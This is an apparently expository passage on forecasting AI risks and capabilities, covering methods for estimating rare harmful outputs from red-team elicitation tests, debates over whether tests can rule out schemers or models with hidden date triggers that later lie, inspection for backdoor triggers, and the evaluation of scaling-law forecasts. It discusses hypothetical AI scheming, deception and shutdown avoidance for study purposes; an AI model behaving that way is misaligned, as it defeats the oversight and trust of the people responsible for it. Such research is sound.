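and estimates K and c from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. For example, suppose the top one in 100 requests reaches a probability of one in a million, and the top one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. The formula gives 0.2% for the top one in 10,000 requests, 1.7% for the top one in 100,000 and 6.5% for the top one in a million.

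The formula comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family for a transformed version of the elicitation probability. In the resulting formula, Q always approaches one as n grows, so the formula can't describe a behaviour whose probability levels off at, say, 1%. A power law without a floor has a similar weakness, and ten points may not be enough to reveal it.

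They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast results for 10,000 or more. They compared it with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of just the highest ones. The table converts the average errors into factors:

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method, typical error | Log-normal method, typical error |
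|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 20 times | 300 times |

The Gumbel forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72%.

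Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but very small. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each request and counted those containing a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted highest probability of such a choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad option the more likely one. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, so the model might behave differently when it can act freely.

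The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the tests, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would require six. All the experiments also drew tests and uses from the same distribution, so the method addresses the small size of tests but not any other difference between tests and real use.

### Different systems with the same test results

Many possible systems would give identical results on any finite set of tests and behave differently elsewhere. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably verify that a model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour follows human values. In his example, a model might have learned either of two rules: tell humans the truth, or tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then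 lie. Both rules fit every observation before that date, so Arvan argues that researchers could not tell which one the model had learned until it was too late.

That date has passed, but a later one can replace it. Random sampling doesn't help either, because a test today can't include a request from next year or a situation in which the model really controls critical infrastructure.

Up to this point the argument needs no prior, and it shows that tests can't make alignment certain. But Arvan also holds that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely many misaligned rules fit the evidence. This step depends on something like a uniform prior, which doesn't exist here. If every rule has a finite description, one can list them all, and no probability distribution gives every item on an infinite list the same probability. Infinitely many harmless rules also fit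 the evidence, such as telling the truth until some date and then telling it more briefly. Counting the rules therefore can't show which kind is more probable.

By the same argument, gravity might hold only until next year. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, anticipates this objection. It accepts that simple explanations can be safely assumed in nature, but not for language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences. That is a better reason for doubt than the number of alternatives, because it concerns how models are produced. In reply, Seth Herd accepts that permanent alignment is impossible "in the limit". Most developers need something weaker, such as a low probability of serious harm over the next year.

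Arvan proposes treating AI as we treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But this also relies on extrapolation, since a model could respond to incentives until some date and then stop.

### Counting hidden goals

Counting arguments are attempts to estimate how likely hidden goals are. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

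*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes two versions of the counting argument from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. Both concern schemers, models that behave well during training so that they can pursue their own goals later. In the strict version, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are "more" schemers and we should expect training to produce one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training prevents it.

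The strict version assumes a uniform prior when it infers what to "expect" from what there are "more" of. Belrose and Pope object that the result then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. One helpful goal among 1,000 equally likely goals has a 0.1% chance, but if the possibilities are just "helpful" and "not helpful", the chance of "helpful" is 50%.

Their main reply is that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that get those 992 problems right, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the remaining problems right. Someone who considered all these functions equally likely would be certain that the network had learned nothing useful, yet such networks do solve new problems.

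Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, and ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fail on held-out examples. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but less than 53% of the test examples, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of the test examples right.

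This refutes the strict argument if it gives every function equal weight. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, several people replied that one should count something other than functions. Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument. Another commenter explained that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so counting settings instead doesn't predict that networks fail to generalise.

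Weighting by simplicity might still favour misaligned goals. Suppose it takes ten bits to specify a goal, and only one combination of those bits means "be helpful". If training sets the bits at random, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible goals are something else. This argument assumes a uniform prior over bits instead of functions, and its conclusion depends on whether training does set them at random.

Another rejoinder is that more training data can't expose a schemer the way new addition problems expose a bad adder, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal. The commenter who made this point conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, which would make schemers less likely if training favours quick computation.

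A sceptic in the same discussion pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The program learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless other rules would also have fitted those episodes. The experiment shows that a program can learn the wrong goal and that a little varied data can correct it, but it is weak evidence about models that could scheme, because this program was far too simple to do so.

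The hazy argument requires only a prior that gives schemers more than a negligible share, not an exactly uniform one, but it provides no way to calculate that share. Belrose and Pope estimate the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but that doesn't follow from rejecting the uniform prior either. They base their estimate partly on the claim that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Santos-Grueiro's model did learn to change its behaviour in response to cues, but only because it was trained to do so.

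They also question whether there are goals to count. On their view, a goal is only a description of patterns in a model's behaviour. If a network instead had a separate component that held its goal, counting its possible contents would be less arbitrary. Behaviour alone may not show whether a network has such a component.

### Evidence from inside the model and from its training

Two systems with the same test results can differ internally. A model that will start lying on a certain date needs some way to register the date and link it to its answers, and researchers could look for this in advance. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) favours methods that reveal causes over those that only find correlations. In activation patching, for example, researchers replace some of a network's internal values with values from another input and check whether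 the answer changes.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trigger, and that an inspection would find 80% of such triggers and never give a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. If the model instead passes tests that models with and without a trigger pass equally often, the probability stays at 10%.

But the developer has to estimate the 80%, most likely from models in which researchers deliberately planted a trigger. Triggers that arise by themselves may be harder to find. Arvan adds that inspections, like tests, cover only a tiny share of the situations a model could meet. Inspections are more informative than he allows, because the same parameters process familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Still, the inspector has to assume that the mechanisms found on test inputs also control the model's behaviour on other inputs.

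Knowledge of the training process could help a forecaster choose a prior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines how the network generalises. A forecaster who understood this could estimate how often a given kind of training produces a given rule, instead of counting the rules that fit.

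The 3/n bound can also apply here, with whole training runs as the trials. If researchers inspected 60 models from independent runs of the same recipe and found no hidden triggers, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs produce a model with a hidden trigger. This assumes that the inspections would have found any trigger and that the next run comes from the same distribution, so the bound does not cover a larger model trained on new data.

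## How forecasts are tested and how they should be qualified

The best test of a forecasting method is to compare its predictions with results not used to make them. Papers on scaling laws have often reported only how well a curve fits the runs used to draw it, which is a much easier test.

### Why a good fit is a poor test

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, showed that the curve that fits existing data best can predict larger training runs less well than another curve. They trained an image-recognition network on up to 500 million examples and measured its error on a separate set of images. They then fitted a power law with a floor using several exponents between 0.24 and 0.40, adjusting the other two constants each time. The curves overlapped closely, and the one with an exponent of 0.24 fitted best. Between one and two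 billion examples, however, the curve with an exponent of 0.40 predicted the error best.

Halving the reducible error takes about 18 times as much data if the exponent is 0.24 and less than six times as much if it is 0.40. The fit couldn't distinguish between these exponents because differences in the exponent and the floor nearly cancelled within the measured range, as in the earlier example of two invented curves.

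Once someone has chosen 0.40 because it worked well on the larger runs, those runs no longer give a fair estimate of its error. A fair estimate would require still larger runs.

*Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) reports goodness of fit separately from error at a larger scale. For a single prediction, it also reports the sign of the error, which shows whether the forecast was too high or too low.

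### Hold-out by scale

Hold-out by scale means fitting a curve to the smaller runs and testing it on the larger ones. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used it to compare formulas, including a new one:

(E − E∞) / (E₀ − E)^a = b · x^(−c)

E is the error at scale x, E∞ is the floor and E₀ is the error from random guessing. When a = 0, the formula is the usual power law with a floor. A positive a lets the curve start flat, while the network does little better than guessing.

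They fitted each formula to runs on five translation tasks with up to 256 million sentence pairs, then predicted the loss at 512 million. A power law without a floor was off by 17% to 26%, one with a floor by 1% to 6%, and the new formula by 1% to 3%. They released data for 90 tasks so others can test rival formulas on the same held-out points, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) does.

These tests extend each curve only by a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about a run a hundred or ten thousand times as large as the biggest pilot. Ideally, a test would extrapolate by the same factor as the forecast, but that leaves little data for fitting the curve. With pilot runs at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute, testing a hundredfold extrapolation to the largest run leaves only the three smallest runs for the fit, and a power law with a floor already has three constants.

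Zhao and Ren also recommend looking for a trend in the errors. For example, if the largest pilot runs all lie above the fitted curve, the slope or the floor may be changing.

### Back-tests from earlier dates

Forecasters can test a method for predicting trends over time by fitting it only to data available at an earlier date and comparing its predictions with later data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* with 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each forecasting method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth.

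They compared six methods. Each started from training compute or release date, and some first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a benchmark score with a sigmoid. One such measure was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other combined several benchmark scores into one. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points:

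| Measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

There were few such models, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The lowest of the six errors is also likely to be somewhat too optimistic, because it is probably lowest partly by chance.

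A back-test hides later results from the fitting program but not from the person who chooses the formula. Someone who picks a sigmoid in 2025 already knows that many benchmark scores have followed one. Registering a forecast before the outcome exists removes this advantage, and publishing the registration stops the forecaster from reporting only successes.

### Errors across many scaling laws

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected results from 485 language models that other researchers had trained and used them to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws. In each family of models, they left out the largest size and predicted its loss from the others.

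The best error the researchers typically obtained was 4%. They consider errors of up to 20% useful for some decisions, since published changes to training mostly alter the loss by between 4% and 50%. But a simple baseline they tested, which assumes that the large model will do no better than the best small one, was off by only 18% on average. A scaling law with an error of 20% may therefore be no better than assuming no progress.

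Even a 4% error is too large for some purposes. It is well over the roughly 1.5% difference between the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla, and more than half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the corrected formula.

The error depended heavily on which data went into the fit. When Choshen and colleagues dropped measurements from the first 10 billion training tokens, the error for some model families fell from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. A single unusual model could make a fit inaccurate, and cross-validation among the small models failed to identify it. The researchers recommend using at least five models, which can be small.

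They also tried borrowing the constants for model size from another family, so that a forecast needs only one model from the new family. For the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from a 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters, the errors were 37%, 25% and 15% when they extrapolated from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

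These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. For a developer choosing between two designs, the direction of the errors can matter more than their size. If both forecasts are 5% too low, the developer still picks the right design.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4. It fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate and shows it on a graph, but gives neither the size of the error nor an uncertainty interval. Readers therefore can't tell whether the prediction was as close as OpenAI should have expected, or closer.

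For programming, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

and registered the predictions internally before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Again OpenAI gives no interval.

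The formula works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. The forecast therefore couldn't test whether GPT-4 would solve problems that small models never solve, which is where an emergent ability would appear.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the ordinary average. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30% each, but their ordinary averages are 50% and 30%. GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67% is an ordinary average over the whole set, so OpenAI's forecast did not predict that score.

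On another task, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, as in the U-shaped scaling described earlier. The task asks whether a bet was worth making given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. OpenAI presents the result as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict rather than a failed forecast.

### Registered formulas for new models

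Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, published predictions about models that had not yet been released. They found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across 77 existing models from 21 families. Within each family, these numbers rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then used a sigmoid to convert the numbers into scores on harder tasks, including four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

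As a first test, they fitted the sigmoid to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the other 30. For arithmetic they lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because so many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores that the test was trivial.

The researchers registered their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They describe the predictions as accurate. Their main measure is the average squared error, which doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. The formulas also give a single score for each model, with no interval to check.

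This was a real test of the sigmoid on unseen models, but the formulas need a new model's standard benchmark scores as input. In May 2024 nobody could have used them to predict how September's models would perform without first predicting those scores. If a new model is near the top of the sigmoid, a forecaster could also do well by predicting a perfect score.

### Forecasts of agent scores for January 2026

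Pimpale and colleagues did forecast from dates. In February 2025 they extended the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings and converted the result into scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI agent has to fix real software faults, they made two forecasts:

- 54% for models using a simple set of tools, which they had tested themselves on 17 models;
- 87% for the best publicly reported result with any tools.

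For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. The forecast score on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, was 0.73.

The 87% forecast is the easiest to check because developers publish their own scores. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the milestones on this benchmark, and Anthropic reported that it scored 80.9%. The forecast was about 6 percentage points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low, because they hadn't allowed for models that use more compute while answering.

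The forecast still did much better than assuming no change. The best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been 62.2%, and predicting that figure again would have missed by nearly 19 points. The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it applies only to Pimpale and colleagues' own tools and limits, and companies test their models with different ones.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the January scores as single numbers, without intervals to check the result against. Their back-tests suggest a rough interval. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 9.5 points, an 80% interval is about 12 points either way, or 75% to 99%, which includes the actual score of 80.9%. However, the back-tests used other benchmarks, and one success is weak evidence that the interval has the right width.

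### Forecasts by panels and individuals

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) to predict progress on four AI benchmarks. When the institute reviewed the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had expected slower progress. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

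The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. If we treat each group as one forecaster, the result fell just outside the superforecasters' central 95% interval and the experts' central 80% interval. The same unexpectedly fast progress affected all four questions, so they are not independent tests. They are better evidence of the direction of the error than of how often such panels are wrong.

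Some individuals did better on technical questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots developing into agents and put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It wrongly predicted a great surge in AI propaganda and the splitting of the internet into ideological blocs. Nardo concludes that technical forecasts have held up better than political ones.

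This record is hard to score because the scenario gave no probabilities. People also pay attention to it now partly because so much of it came true, so an estimate of how accurate such scenarios usually are would have to include the forgotten ones from 2021.

### What a prediction interval includes

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. It has to allow for random variation between training runs, uncertainty about the fitted constants, and the possibility that the formula is wrong, but most intervals allow for only the first two.

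Choshen and colleagues cite differences in loss of up to 3.5% between runs that differ only in their random seed. Lourie and colleagues add that limited tuning and noise in measuring the loss also affect each point. They note that if the floor were known, fitting a scaling law would amount to fitting a straight line to logarithms. The standard error of a forecast would then be

s · √(1 + 1/n + (u* − ū)² / Σ(uᵢ − ū)²)

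where n is the number of pilot runs, uᵢ is the logarithm of each run's compute, ū is their average, u* is the logarithm of the large run's compute, and s is the typical scatter around the line. The 1 under the root represents noise in the large run itself, and the other two terms represent uncertainty about the line. Only the last term grows with distance.

Suppose a developer has five pilot runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and their reducible losses scatter by 1% around the line. The forecast's standard error is 1.4% for a run ten times as large as the biggest pilot and 2.2% for one ten thousand times as large. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors each way, or 4.6% and 7.0% of the reducible loss. These intervals are narrow because the calculation treats the floor and the power law as certain.

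A narrow interval can still miss the true value. Schram and colleagues used their Gaussian process to predict missing training curves, then fitted a scaling law to the real and predicted curves together. They repeated this ten times for each of three sets of real curves. The scaling law fitted to all the real curves had a slope of −0.056.

| Compute spent on real curves, share of full set | Predicted slope and spread | Miss, as a multiple of the spread |
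|---|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 ± 0.002 | 6.5 |
| 34% | −0.052 ± 0.005 | 0.8 |
| 85% | −0.059 ± 0.006 | 0.5 |

The forecast with the smallest spread was the only one that clearly missed. An error of 0.013 in the slope adds about 3% to the predicted loss for every tenfold increase in compute. All ten repetitions used the same real curves and assumed a power law without a floor, so the spread mainly shows how repeatable the procedure is.

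Schram and colleagues call the result a probabilistic scaling law. It gives a range of slopes and intercepts but assigns no probability to any other formula.

### Uncertainty over the formula

A forecaster can allow for a wrong formula by fitting several and combining their forecasts. The two invented curves from earlier, one with a floor and one without, nearly agree over the pilot runs but predict losses of 1.50 and 1.34 at a million times the compute of the smallest run. If each forecast has a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.04, the intervals run from 1.46 to 1.54 and from 1.30 to 1.38, so at least one must miss the actual loss. If both formulas are equally probable, the combined 95% interval runs from about 1.31 to 1.53, nearly three times as wide as either. The average of the two forecasts, 1.42, is unlikely under either formula, so the forecaster should report the range or both values.

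The pilot runs can change the weights. If their results are four times as probable under the formula with a floor as under the alternative, its weight rises from 50% to 80%. But the pilot runs can't change the relative weights of formulas that differ only beyond the largest pilot, so the forecaster has to choose those weights on other grounds.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) applies the type of network behind LC-PFN to scaling curves. Its tests include curves with double descent, in which error rises before falling again. Such a method can assign probability to curves of many shapes, but only if its prior includes them.

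One can check forecast intervals by counting how often they contain the outcome, but this takes many forecasts. With only ten, a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome half the time still has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, and one whose intervals contain it 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer. Forecasts about the same year or the same models are even less informative, because they tend to fail together.

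### What a forecast should state

A wide interval is more honest than a narrow one that leaves out the main uncertainty, but it can be so wide that no result could contradict it. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) thought it possible that language models would surpass human experts at most cognitive work within three to five years, but also possible that they would improve only in ordinary ways. He therefore asked people who believe in a limit to name in advance the result that would change their minds. He also said he would become more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs of current ones.

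A forecaster should also say what has to stay the same for the forecast to hold. Carlini's example is NASA, whose share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. Someone extrapolating from the progress of space flight in the mid-1960s was assuming that this funding would continue, but within five years NASA's share had halved.

Pimpale and colleagues stated much of what a reader needs to check their forecast for SWE-bench Verified. A fully qualified version, written in February 2025, could have looked like this:

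| What to state | The forecast |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Best publicly reported success rate in January 2026, with any tools: 87% |
| Range observed | Results for models released up to early 2025, including 62.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Distance extended | About 11 months, and about 25 percentage points above that result |
| Formula | A straight line from release date to Chatbot Arena rating, then a sigmoid that levels off at 100% |
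| Rivals | The five other methods in the back-test, and a sigmoid with a lower ceiling in case some tasks are faulty |
| What has to stay the same | The growth in ratings, the link between ratings and scores, and the effort that developers put into tools |
| Interval | 75% to 99%, with a probability of 80%, if errors are like those in the back-test |
| What would count against it | A best score below 75%, or a rival method that comes closer on several benchmarks |
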